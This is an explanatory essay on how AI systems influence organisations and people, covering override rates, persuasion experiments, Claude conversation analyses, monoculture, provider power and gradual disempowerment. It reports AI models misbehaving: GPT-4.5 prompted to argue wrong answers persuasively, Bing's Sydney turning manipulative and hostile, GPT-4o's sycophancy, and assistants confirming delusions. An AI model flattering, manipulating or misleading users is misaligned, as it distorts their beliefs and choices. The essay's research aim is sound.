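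Randomly assigning who uses the AI system gives the clearest answer. Köbis and colleagues used random assignment to show that people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine. But such experiments take planning, and many organisations know only how often people override the system, which their software may record anyway.

### What an override rate hides

Suppose the housing office's assistant also suggests a priority for each complaint, and officials change 40 of its 1,000 suggestions in a month. The manager can't tell from this 4% override rate alone whether the assistant is good. The rate would be the same if 960 suggestions were correct and the officials caught the other 40, if 200 were wrong and they caught only 40 of them, or if they rejected 40 good suggestions and accepted every bad one.

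*The Decision to Verify* (2026) uses "overreliance" for accepting incorrect output and "underreliance" for rejecting correct output. To measure either, the office has to know which suggestions were right. An experienced official could prioritise a random sample of letters without seeing the suggestions, and the office could then count how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong.

Even an office that knows this can't tell how much the assistant influences its officials, because they may accept a suggestion that they would have chosen anyway. Suppose they set their own priority for each letter before they see the assistant's, and the two match on 850 letters. On the other 150, they switch to the assistant's priority 110 times and keep their own 40 times. The override rate is still 4%, but the assistant has changed 11% of the decisions. If they had disagreed on only 45 letters and switched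 on five, the override rate would again be 4%, but the assistant would have changed 0.5% of the decisions.

This procedure may understate the influence, since people who have committed to an answer may defend it. Officials who see the suggestion first may never form a view of their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In older research on aviation and monitoring tasks, people acted on incorrect advice and also overlooked problems that the system had failed to flag. An override rate does not count the second kind of error, because if the assistant leaves a child's asthma out of its summary, for example, the official has nothing to overrule.

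### Experiments with wrong advice

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people notice that an AI advisor is unreliable. Psychology undergraduates answered 30 hard questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and answered them again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. Depending on the participant's group, it argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued against the participant's own answer.

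The table shows how many participants switched to the model's answer in that last conversation. In the first two experiments, the researchers chose the question the participant was least confident about, and the model was wrong about half the time. In the third, they chose the correct answer the participant was most confident about, so the model was always wrong.

| Experiment | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | Model had always been right | Model had been right half the time | Model had always been wrong |
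|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 people, about half of whom talked to the model) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, same experiment | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, people followed a model that had been wrong four times in a row about as readily as one that had been right each time. The small gap in the last row is not statistically significant. An employer who saw only the acceptance rates in the second experiment could not have told the good model from the bad one. With feedback, people became more careful, but 61% still followed the bad model on questions they were unsure about.

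Participants were better at resisting false claims when they knew something about the subject. The first conversation always concerned a question they felt sure about. Across the first two experiments combined, when the model disagreed with them in that conversation, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. On questions they were unsure about, it persuaded them about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Those questions are probably closer to ordinary use, because people usually consult an assistant about things they don't know.

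The third experiment also shows that the arguments matter. Participants who saw only a one-line message from "the LLM Assistant" naming an answer switched to the wrong answer 17% of the time, compared with 42% for those who talked to the model. In a fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65% of the time.

These rates are probably higher than in most offices. Jones and colleagues told the model to be as persuasive as possible, allowed it to make things up, and picked questions that people get wrong about half the time. They also had no control group that reconsidered the questions without the model. For the first two experiments, they estimated from participants' stated confidence that about 40% would have switched by chance on the questions they were least sure about, so the model's own effect there is well below 90%. Chance matters much less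 in the third experiment, because people who are 95% confident seldom change their answer by chance.

The comparison between the groups with and without feedback is the most useful result for the housing office, because its officials seldom learn that a priority was wrong unless a tenant complains or a ceiling collapses. If the office checked a sample of the assistant's suggestions each week and told officials which were wrong, they might learn when to distrust it.

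### What people say to an assistant

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. By the paper's definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

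A transcript rarely shows what somebody's values are, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three scales:

- For reality distortion, a severe case is one in which the assistant confirms a delusion, for example that the government is plotting against the user.
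- For value judgement distortion, it is one in which the user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant.
- For action distortion, it is one in which the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

Severe cases were rare. Reality distortion was the most common kind, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. The other two kinds occurred in one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% on software development. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of reality distortion among them if its rate were the same as Claude's.

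They also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and, for example, acted on it. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude, which they then regretted. Some wrote "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgements, perhaps only because people seldom report back that a moral opinion was not their own.

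A classifier applied to transcripts can't show what a person would have done without the assistant. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave her husband, hears that she should, and leaves him may have already decided to go, or a friend might have given her the same advice. The classifier also can't detect what happens after a conversation ends, and because it processes each conversation separately, it can't follow a user who brings the same worry to Claude every night for a month. It also has trouble with games and unusual relationships. Its category for users who treat the assistant as an authority included users who made Claude call them "Master".

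Severe cases are rare, so even a few mistakes by the model can distort the estimate of how common they are. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case rated severe would still count as within one level. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would come to 0.05%, which is most of the 0.076%. The estimate could also be too low, because the first model discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers say their figures are not precise estimates.

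To look for a trend, the researchers applied the same ratings to over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise also appeared within high-risk subjects, so a change in what people talk about can't fully explain it. But it may reflect a change in who leaves feedback or a greater willingness to confide in Claude.

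Users gave these conversations more approval than average, even when they had apparently adopted a false belief, but approval was well below average when they had acted on advice they regretted. A thumbs up is therefore as ambiguous as an accepted suggestion, since people who believe something false don't know to object. Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to the argument that humanity may gradually lose influence, but their data cover only individuals in single conversations.

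### When many organisations use the same system

If many organisations use the same AI system, their decisions may become more alike, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy every field if all the farmers plant the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, argue that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing goes wrong with it and it is better than the people it replaces.

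In an invented example, two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm's own recruiters rank the outstanding candidate first 75% of the time and last 25% of the time. An algorithm that both firms can buy ranks that candidate first 90% of the time and last 10% of the time.

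Suppose two firms are considering a good candidate, whom a hiring algorithm would misjudge 10% of the time and each firm's own recruiters 25% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, they get the same list and both reject her when it misjudges her, so she finds a job 90% of the time. If both use their own recruiters and the two teams make mistakes independently, she misses out only when both misjudge her. That happens 25% × 25% = 6.25% of the time, so she finds a job 93.75% of the time. In this example, the market does better with two independent judgements, even though each is less accurate than the algorithm's.

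The firms will still buy the algorithm. The table shows the chance that your firm hires her:

| | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its own recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Your firm uses the algorithm | 45% | 56% |
| Your firm uses its own recruiters | 41% | 47% |

Your firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does. But if both firms buy it, each has a 45% chance of hiring her, down from 47% if neither did.

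Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen with any number of candidates if two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent lists have different people at the top, the top person on either list is on average better than the second person on it. The other is that the firm that chooses second does better when the firm that chose first used a less accurate list. Both conditions hold in some standard models of ranking but not in others. In one widely used model, it makes no difference whether the firms share a list.

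The harm also has limits. In the example, an algorithm that misjudged the outstanding candidate only 5% of the time would be better for everyone, even if both firms used it. In one case Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated, the firms lost about 4% of the value of the people they hired. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result fell from about 0.552 to 0.551. They point out that losses like these would be hard to notice.

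Raghavan has since defended monoculture against several of its critics in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). One worry is that a shared algorithm shuts some people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one however many algorithms there are. A candidate whom one firm rejects may be the next firm's first choice, because the people ranked above her already have jobs. They also note that an algorithm could combine many independent judgements. In the hiring example, an algorithm that drew on both teams of recruiters could find the outstanding candidate whenever either team did.

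The argument about jobs depends on the number of places being fixed. Lenders don't have a fixed number of loans to give out, so if they all reject anyone below the same score, they can all turn down the same person. The argument doesn't apply to the housing office's tenants either, because a tenant can't ask another office to fix her damp bedroom. If every office uses one model and that model underrates letters in poor English, tenants who write such letters wait longer everywhere.

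Hedden and Raghavan find another objection more convincing: if every firm follows one ranking, nobody hires the people it underrates, so nobody finds out that it was wrong about them. In their simulations, 1,000 people take turns choosing between two options, and each picks the one that has done better so far. People more often end up knowing which option is better when they are split into separate groups that don't see each other's results. Other economic models suggest that firms limit the damage themselves. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms do much better when they consider their rivals' likely choices than when they simply follow the ranking.

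### Do different models make different mistakes?

Organisations might try to avoid monoculture by buying from different providers, but this works only if the providers' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct and three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

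Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A customer who switches from one leading provider to another may therefore get much the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which 20 models scored real résumés and each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a different model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' choices had been independent, only about 0.3% (0.75^20) would have got none. Some of the 20% may have been poorly suited to the job. When each firm could hire one person, the applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they wanted if all the firms used the same model, because the strongest applicants had several offers to choose from.

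The agreement may be less surprising than the figure of one third suggests. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two students who had never met would often choose the same one. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how often independent models ought to agree, and on which models and questions the researchers include. But the reason for the agreement makes little difference to a customer who wants a second opinion.

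Correlation can be turned into a rough count of independent opinions. If N forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of one model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten copies were worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to predict the outcomes of 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro says is typical of human forecasters. With a correlation of 0.77, someone who consults all three models gets the equivalent of about 1.2 independent opinions.

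Shared errors affect the world only if people adopt them. Spiro also tested whether forecasts on Metaculus moved towards the models' answers after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch. They did, but only about as much as one would expect from people learning more about the true outcome. The remaining effect of the models was small and not statistically significant, though with so few questions the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The later forecasts also dated from just after 1 February 2023, when few people can have relied on chatbots for long and nobody could have used the three models he tested.

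The forecasters on Metaculus are also unusually hard to mislead, because they were much more accurate than any of the models and they eventually learn whether they were right. The students in the experiments without feedback had neither advantage.

### A change in how scientists write

Scientific writing provides one of the clearest measurements of a change in shared practice. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), by Kobak and colleagues, compared how often each word appeared in abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical research, with the frequency expected from earlier trends. Hundreds of words suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release. These were mainly verbs and adjectives of style, whereas earlier shifts had mostly involved nouns connected with a topic.

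The surplus gives a minimum for the number of abstracts that language models have written or edited. Suppose that, on the earlier trend, 1% of abstracts would contain "delve", and that 6% now do. Each abstract counts once, however often it uses the word, so models must have written or edited at least 5% of abstracts. Using lists of such words, Kobak and colleagues estimated that language models had processed at least 10% of PubMed abstracts in 2024, or about 150,000 papers a year. The true share is probably higher, because a model can rewrite an abstract without using any of the listed words.

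The timing alone doesn't prove that ChatGPT was responsible. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) provides some further evidence. The researchers took 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and had ChatGPT summarise each one and then write a new abstract from the summary. They could then look for words that ChatGPT used much more than the scientists had and that had also become more common in published abstracts without any obvious explanation.

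*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) extends the method to another language and to abstracts published up to 2026. As a check, it uses abstracts from 2022, nearly all written before ChatGPT existed. Any surplus in that year must have another cause, such as a change of topic or journal format. The paper also interprets the minimum more cautiously, as the share of abstracts whose wording departs from the earlier trend. Scientists who have read a lot of AI-edited prose may start using the words common in it, and their abstracts would count towards the surplus even if they wrote them without AI.

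Both routes are forms of influence, but only the first stops if the scientists lose access to the model. Neither is evidence that scientists now choose different questions or reach different conclusions. To test whether a model changes their conclusions, researchers could give scientists the data from a finished study, let only some of them use a model to help write it up, and compare the claims in their abstracts.

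## Whose influence is it?

Even if ChatGPT changed the vocabulary of biomedical abstracts, it is uncertain whose influence that was. OpenAI trained the model and decided who could use it. Universities and journals allowed scientists to use it. Its frequent use of "delve" came out of training, and probably nobody chose it. The pressure to publish many papers quickly made the model attractive, and that pressure comes from no one in particular. An AI system's influence might therefore belong to the provider, the organisation that deploys it, the model or nobody.

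### The provider

A provider decides who may use its models, for what purposes, at what price and for how long. It most routinely uses this control when it retires a model. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), OpenAI gave six months' notice in June that it would remove these models from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. After 11 December, a program that still requests GPT-5 gets an error. Versions that customers have trained further on their own examples stop working the same day.

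Google sometimes does this differently. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that from 1 December Google redirects requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones. The customer's software keeps running, but the answers, speed and cost change. A redirect would keep the housing office's assistant working on the day, but it would be riskier afterwards, because officials could go on trusting the assistant without knowing that a different model now writes the paragraphs. An error message would at least prompt the office to test the replacement.

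Retirement can also raise the price. Providers charge per million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-5 mini costs $0.25 for input and $2.00 for output, while the replacement that OpenAI recommends, GPT-6.1 Terra, costs $1.00 and $5.00. Suppose the housing office sends in 10,000 letters a month of 800 tokens each and gets back paragraphs of 100 tokens:

GPT-5 mini: 8 × $0.25 + 1 × $2.00 = $4

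GPT-6.1 Terra: 8 × $1.00 + 1 × $5.00 = $13

The bill more than triples, but the extra $9 is less than the cost of an official's hour. A cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, would cut the bill to $1.30. All three figures may be too low, because models that reason before answering use more tokens. The office would spend far more on staff time, since rewriting and testing its instructions because of the retirement might take 60 hours. OpenAI decides when the office has to do that work. The recommended model can also change in the meantime. In mid-November, TecAdmin listed GPT-6.1 Sol as a replacement for the GPT-5 family, but by December OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.2 Sol.

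A customer can avoid this timetable by running an open model on its own server, where no provider can retire it. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they resell.

### OpenAI and Cursor

A dispute in 2026 tested a provider's control over access to its models. Cursor is a popular AI coding tool that offers models from several providers. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which now also owns the social network X (formerly Twitter) and the AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end its contract to supply Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

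OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It complained that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), he admitted that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its own models. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed and left its existing models available, but refused to supply new ones, including Astra, which it was about to release.

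OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that when 12 November came, it extended access without setting a new date. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). SpaceX had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build, after xAI's models, and the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections governing how customers may use OpenAI's models and their output, but neither company has explained these in any detail. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) notes that they didn't disclose the financial terms either.

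The case supports the view that influence lies with the provider. OpenAI could threaten, without consulting developers, to remove its models from a tool they used every day. It withheld its newest models from Cursor for three months, and SpaceX eventually accepted extra conditions. In Emerson's terms, OpenAI's power was the amount of resistance it could have overcome. But nobody outside the two companies knows what SpaceX conceded, so it is hard to say how much power OpenAI had.

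Cursor's alternatives are evidence on the other side. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, played down the loss, saying OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's business. Engadget reports this as 5% of customers, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reports it as 5% of traffic, and the two could differ a lot if a few customers generate much of the traffic. Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Developers who wanted OpenAI's models could have paid OpenAI directly and connected their own accounts, although, according to Tom's Guide, this would not have covered autocomplete, automations or cloud agents. They could also have installed OpenAI's own coding extension.

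OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic relays guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX may have wanted to protect a product that had just cost it $60 billion. SpaceX may also hope to rent computing power to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. If these unconfirmed guesses are right, OpenAI also needed something from SpaceX, which limited how far it could go.

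Governments can also restrict which models a company uses. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, citing CNBC, reports that Cursor built its own coding model, Composer 2, on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot can't withdraw a copy that Cursor already has. But after two committees of the U.S. House of Representatives investigated, Cursor told them it would explore phasing out Chinese models.

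### The organisation that deploys the system

Managers at the housing office decide which letters go to the assistant, what instructions it gets, and whether an official must also read the original. The provider may never have thought about damp. A manager can also use the assistant to avoid an argument. It is easier to tell a tenant "the system ranked you lower" than "we decided that illness counts for less than property damage", even if the manager wrote the instruction that produced the ranking.

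Politicians have done this too. In August 2020, after the government had dropped the algorithm that set A-level grades, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. But the algorithm had kept grades close to those of earlier years, as the education secretary had instructed that spring, so Johnson was presenting a government decision as a malfunction.

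Air Canada made a similar argument to a tribunal in British Columbia, suggesting that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions. In 2022 the chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his journey. This was wrong, and when the airline refused to pay, he took the case to the tribunal. In 2024 the tribunal rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

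The tribunal decided who had to pay for the mistake, which is a separate question from whose influence caused it. A company can be fully responsible for a decision it didn't make. Air Canada chose to put a chatbot on its website and let customers rely on it, but apparently no manager chose the false answer.

An organisation may also have less choice than it seems. A small office buys whatever its software vendor offers, and the vendor chooses the model. Employees may have adopted a product as their standard tool before any manager signs a contract, as Anthropic's prospectus describes. Providers set the defaults, and few customers change them. Managers may believe they will fall behind if they refuse to use AI, in which case their competitors influence the decision more than the managers do.

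### The model

Developers choose a model's training data and the behaviour they reward, but the model can still have tendencies that nobody asked for. If thousands of organisations use it, they all get these tendencies, whatever their managers want.

In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes called itself Sydney and became emotional, manipulative or hostile. Users posted the conversations online and newspapers reported them, so text about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) report in *Gradual Disempowerment* that models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, take on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. They see this as an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily.

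The example is weaker than it looks. The source cited for the claim about Llama is dated 2023, a year before Meta released that model, so the reference must contain a mistake. The model's ability to imitate Sydney when prompted may also only reflect Sydney's fame, since it could imitate Hamlet too. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the actual harm was small and add that companies now usually adjust their chatbots to prevent such behaviour.

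A clearer case is ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people were using, and it began praising users so extravagantly that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added new signals to the training, including one based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and that together these had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

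Nobody at OpenAI set out to make a model that flattered users. Some testers felt that something was slightly off about the model, but OpenAI released it because its other test results were good. Once a provider knows about a tendency and can remove it, leaving it in place is the provider's choice. The influence is most plausibly the model's own when nobody has noticed the tendency, or when nobody knows how to remove it without making the model worse.

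Errors shared by models from different companies are better evidence that the model itself has influence, because no single provider chose them and a customer can't avoid them by switching. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' proposal to count AI systems as a fourth societal actor is most plausible for shared tendencies like these. But even these have no effect until an organisation acts on the model's output, and the organisation could limit the damage by having people check the answers.

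### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over their institutions without anyone taking it from them. They observe that, although nothing guarantees it, economies, states and cultures mostly provide what people want. This is partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. But they think the more important, though less visible, reason is that these systems can't run without people.

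In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas are paid to provide it, and because the customer is paid to work too. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police to obey orders, and they can refuse. Culture also depends on people, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them.

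If AI replaces people in most of these roles, the limits weaken. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the replacement, because firms that keep people in charge of decisions would be slower than firms that don't. An AI system can be copied for the price of the computing power, while a person takes years to train, and minimum wages and payroll taxes apply only to people. Expectations add to the effect, because students and employers who think AI will soon do a job stop investing in the skill, leaving fewer people who could do it.

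This reasoning is close to Emerson's. If the power of citizens over a state equals the state's dependence on them, their power falls when the state finds another source of what they provide. Suppose a state gets 90% of its revenue from taxes on its citizens. If they withheld half of those taxes, the state would lose 45% of its revenue. If AI companies later provide 80% of revenue and citizens 20%, withholding half would cost the state only 10%. Citizens could still vote, but the government would lose less by ignoring them.

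Kulveit and colleagues find that using one institution to correct another may only shift the problem. For example, a state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income so that people could keep buying what they want, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies with growing profits could also spend more on lobbying, as tobacco companies did for decades.

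In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are richer than today but have less and less say in what the economy produces and what their governments do. In the more extreme one, people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. They think this loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and might even lead to human extinction. On their account, the influence belongs to nobody. The loss could happen without any AI system seeking power, even if each one did exactly what its operator asked.

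Their best historical evidence is the "rentier state", which relies mainly on income such as oil revenue and can therefore neglect its citizens. Political scientists disagree about how general this pattern is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make governments more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil did have this effect, but only from the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry from foreign companies. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether states or private companies control the income from AI.

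Being needed also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Plantation owners in the American South relied on enslaved people's labour and treated them brutally, because they could use force to stop them leaving. An institution's need for people gives them influence over it only if they can refuse to take part. People can also be treated well without being needed. Many states pay pensions and care for severely disabled people, though they don't need the recipients' work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these people have votes, and relatives whom the state does need. As they point out, nobody has yet seen a society that needed hardly any human work, so we can't settle the matter from history.

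### Replies to the argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a very different view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people will remain in control of AI and that its effects will arrive over decades. They still consider it important, and compare it to electricity and the internet. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of products, and both from the adoption of those products and the reorganisation of work around them. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners rebuilt them around the new power source. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use.

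Businesses' slow adoption of AI fits their prediction. But it is a weak reply to an argument about gradual change, because it implies that people would lose influence later rather than keep it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of control is a stronger reply. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep people in charge to lose to firms that don't, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms that can't control their AI to lose, because customers, insurers and courts punish accidents. They count audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs as control, as well as having a person approve every action. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising it. Institutions would then still need people, who could refuse to cooperate.

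The evidence on this is mixed. The software company that He and colleagues studied let human review of code decline and had suffered no visible harm from it by April 2026. But its developers still made the requests, so Narayanan and Kapoor could argue that human work had moved from checking code to specifying it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out society's response. He thinks they treat technology as the main cause of social change, with people mostly reacting to it. In their account, he argues, feedback only speeds up the loss of influence, and no serious opposition forms. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

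People also respond to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, even if it was sound. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause strikes, bans or political upheaval before such AI exists. He calls such a break a social singularity. His historical comparisons are illustrations, as he admits, and don't show how likely a social singularity is.

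Small examples of resistance already exist. Duolingo's chief executive retreated from his rule on hiring, and British ministers gave up the grading algorithm after protests. Jedlička goes too far when he claims that Kulveit and colleagues consider only reinforcing feedback. They discuss strikes, regulation and redistribution, and give reasons why each might fail. The two sides disagree about whether these responses will usually fail, and neither has measured that. Jedlička's alternative is not reassuring either, because he expects serious social conflict.

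Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing over a great deal of work doesn't permanently disempower people if they keep the right to decide, have something to replace the system with, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. Evidence that people are delegating more therefore doesn't show that they can't take the work back. The Polish endoscopists are relevant because people who lose a skill also lose part of their ability to take the work back.

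### People whom the standard doesn't fit

An older criticism of actor-network theory applies to every attempt to say whose influence is at work. In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), the political theorist Langdon Winner complained that sociologists of technology, including Latour and Callon, studied in detail how groups negotiated over a new technology but said little about what it then did to people. He also argued that they overlooked people who had no part in the negotiations, perhaps because somebody had deliberately kept them out, and that they avoided judging whether the result was good or bad.

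Susan Leigh Star made a related point in 1991, using her own allergy to onions as an example. When she ordered a hamburger without onions at McDonald's, she had to wait far longer than everyone else, so she found it quicker to take the standard hamburger and scrape the onions off. McDonald's is convenient for most customers, but it creates extra work for people who keep kosher, can't eat salt or are allergic to onions. The restaurant doesn't record that work because the customers do it themselves. Star concluded that a network can be stable for some people at the expense of others, and that an observer who follows its managers will notice only the stability.

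In the housing office, a tenant whose handwritten letters confuse the assistant may phone three times or ask her daughter to type the complaint. The office's records then show one complaint, dealt with normally. If the tenant gives up, they show nothing. Neither a map of suppliers nor the rate at which officials overrule the assistant reflects the daughter's work.

Latour replies in *Reassembling the social* that sociologists have to explain power and inequality, so they can't also use them as the explanation. Saying that a tenant waits longer because the powerful neglect the poor doesn't help anyone who wants to change this. It would help more to know that the online form has no field for a second illness, that the instruction to the model ranks leaks above asthma, and that the contract sets a charge for every change to either.

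This answers Winner's suspicion that the theory can't deal with power, but is a weaker reply to Star. An observer may start with the tenant instead of the provider, and Star herself used ideas from actor-network theory in this way. But the theory doesn't require this, and it is much easier to follow a company that publishes announcements than a tenant who has stopped writing. To find her, somebody would have to knock on doors and ask who has damp and never reported it.

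### How to tell the answers apart

Suppose tenants who write in poor English wait longer for repairs. An investigator could write pairs of letters that describe the same damp, one in fluent English and one in poor English, and have two offices process them with each of two models and with no AI. The table gives invented figures for how many extra days the poorly written letter waits.

| | Officials alone | With model M | With model N |
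|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Office B | 2 | 8 | 2 |

Model M adds six days in both offices and model N adds none, so most of the delay comes from using M. The remaining two or three days come from the officials. If M had added six days only in office A, the cause would be M combined with something particular to that office, such as its instructions. Dividing the six days between the model and the office would then make no sense, because neither would cause the delay alone.

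The experiment can't show whether anybody wanted the six-day delay M caused. To find out, the investigator would need the provider's training guidelines and test reports, and the messages in which managers discussed the purchase. If the provider knew that M penalised poor English and sold it anyway, the delay is the provider's influence. If the manager had seen the figures and bought M because it was cheap, the delay is partly the office's influence too.

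| Whose influence | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's | Decisions change in many organisations when the provider changes the model, the price or the terms | Customers switch provider quickly and their decisions stay the same |
| The organisation's | Organisations with the same model decide differently, in ways that their managers asked for | Every organisation gets the same result, whatever its instructions |
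| The model's | The same tendency appears under many different instructions, and nobody asked for it | The provider trained the model to do this, or knew about it and could have removed it |
| Nobody's | Organisations change in the same direction whichever model they use, and those that hold back lose money or staff | Some organisations hold back and do just as well |

Evidence that the influence belongs to nobody takes longest to collect, because it concerns a trend across many institutions. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money these systems spend without supervision. Increases in these figures would show that AI is doing more, but people might still be able to overrule it. A more direct measure of human control would be whether institutions still change course when people complain,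 strike or vote against them.

Researchers could also test Kulveit and colleagues' central idea, that institutions serve people because they need them, without waiting for more AI. Some housing offices are funded by their tenants' rents, while others receive a fixed grant whether or not the tenants stay. If both kinds respond equally fast to the same repair complaints under the same rules, then needing the tenants matters less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, at least for repairs. If the rent-funded offices are faster, an office that no longer needs its tenants' money may also become slower to repair their homes.

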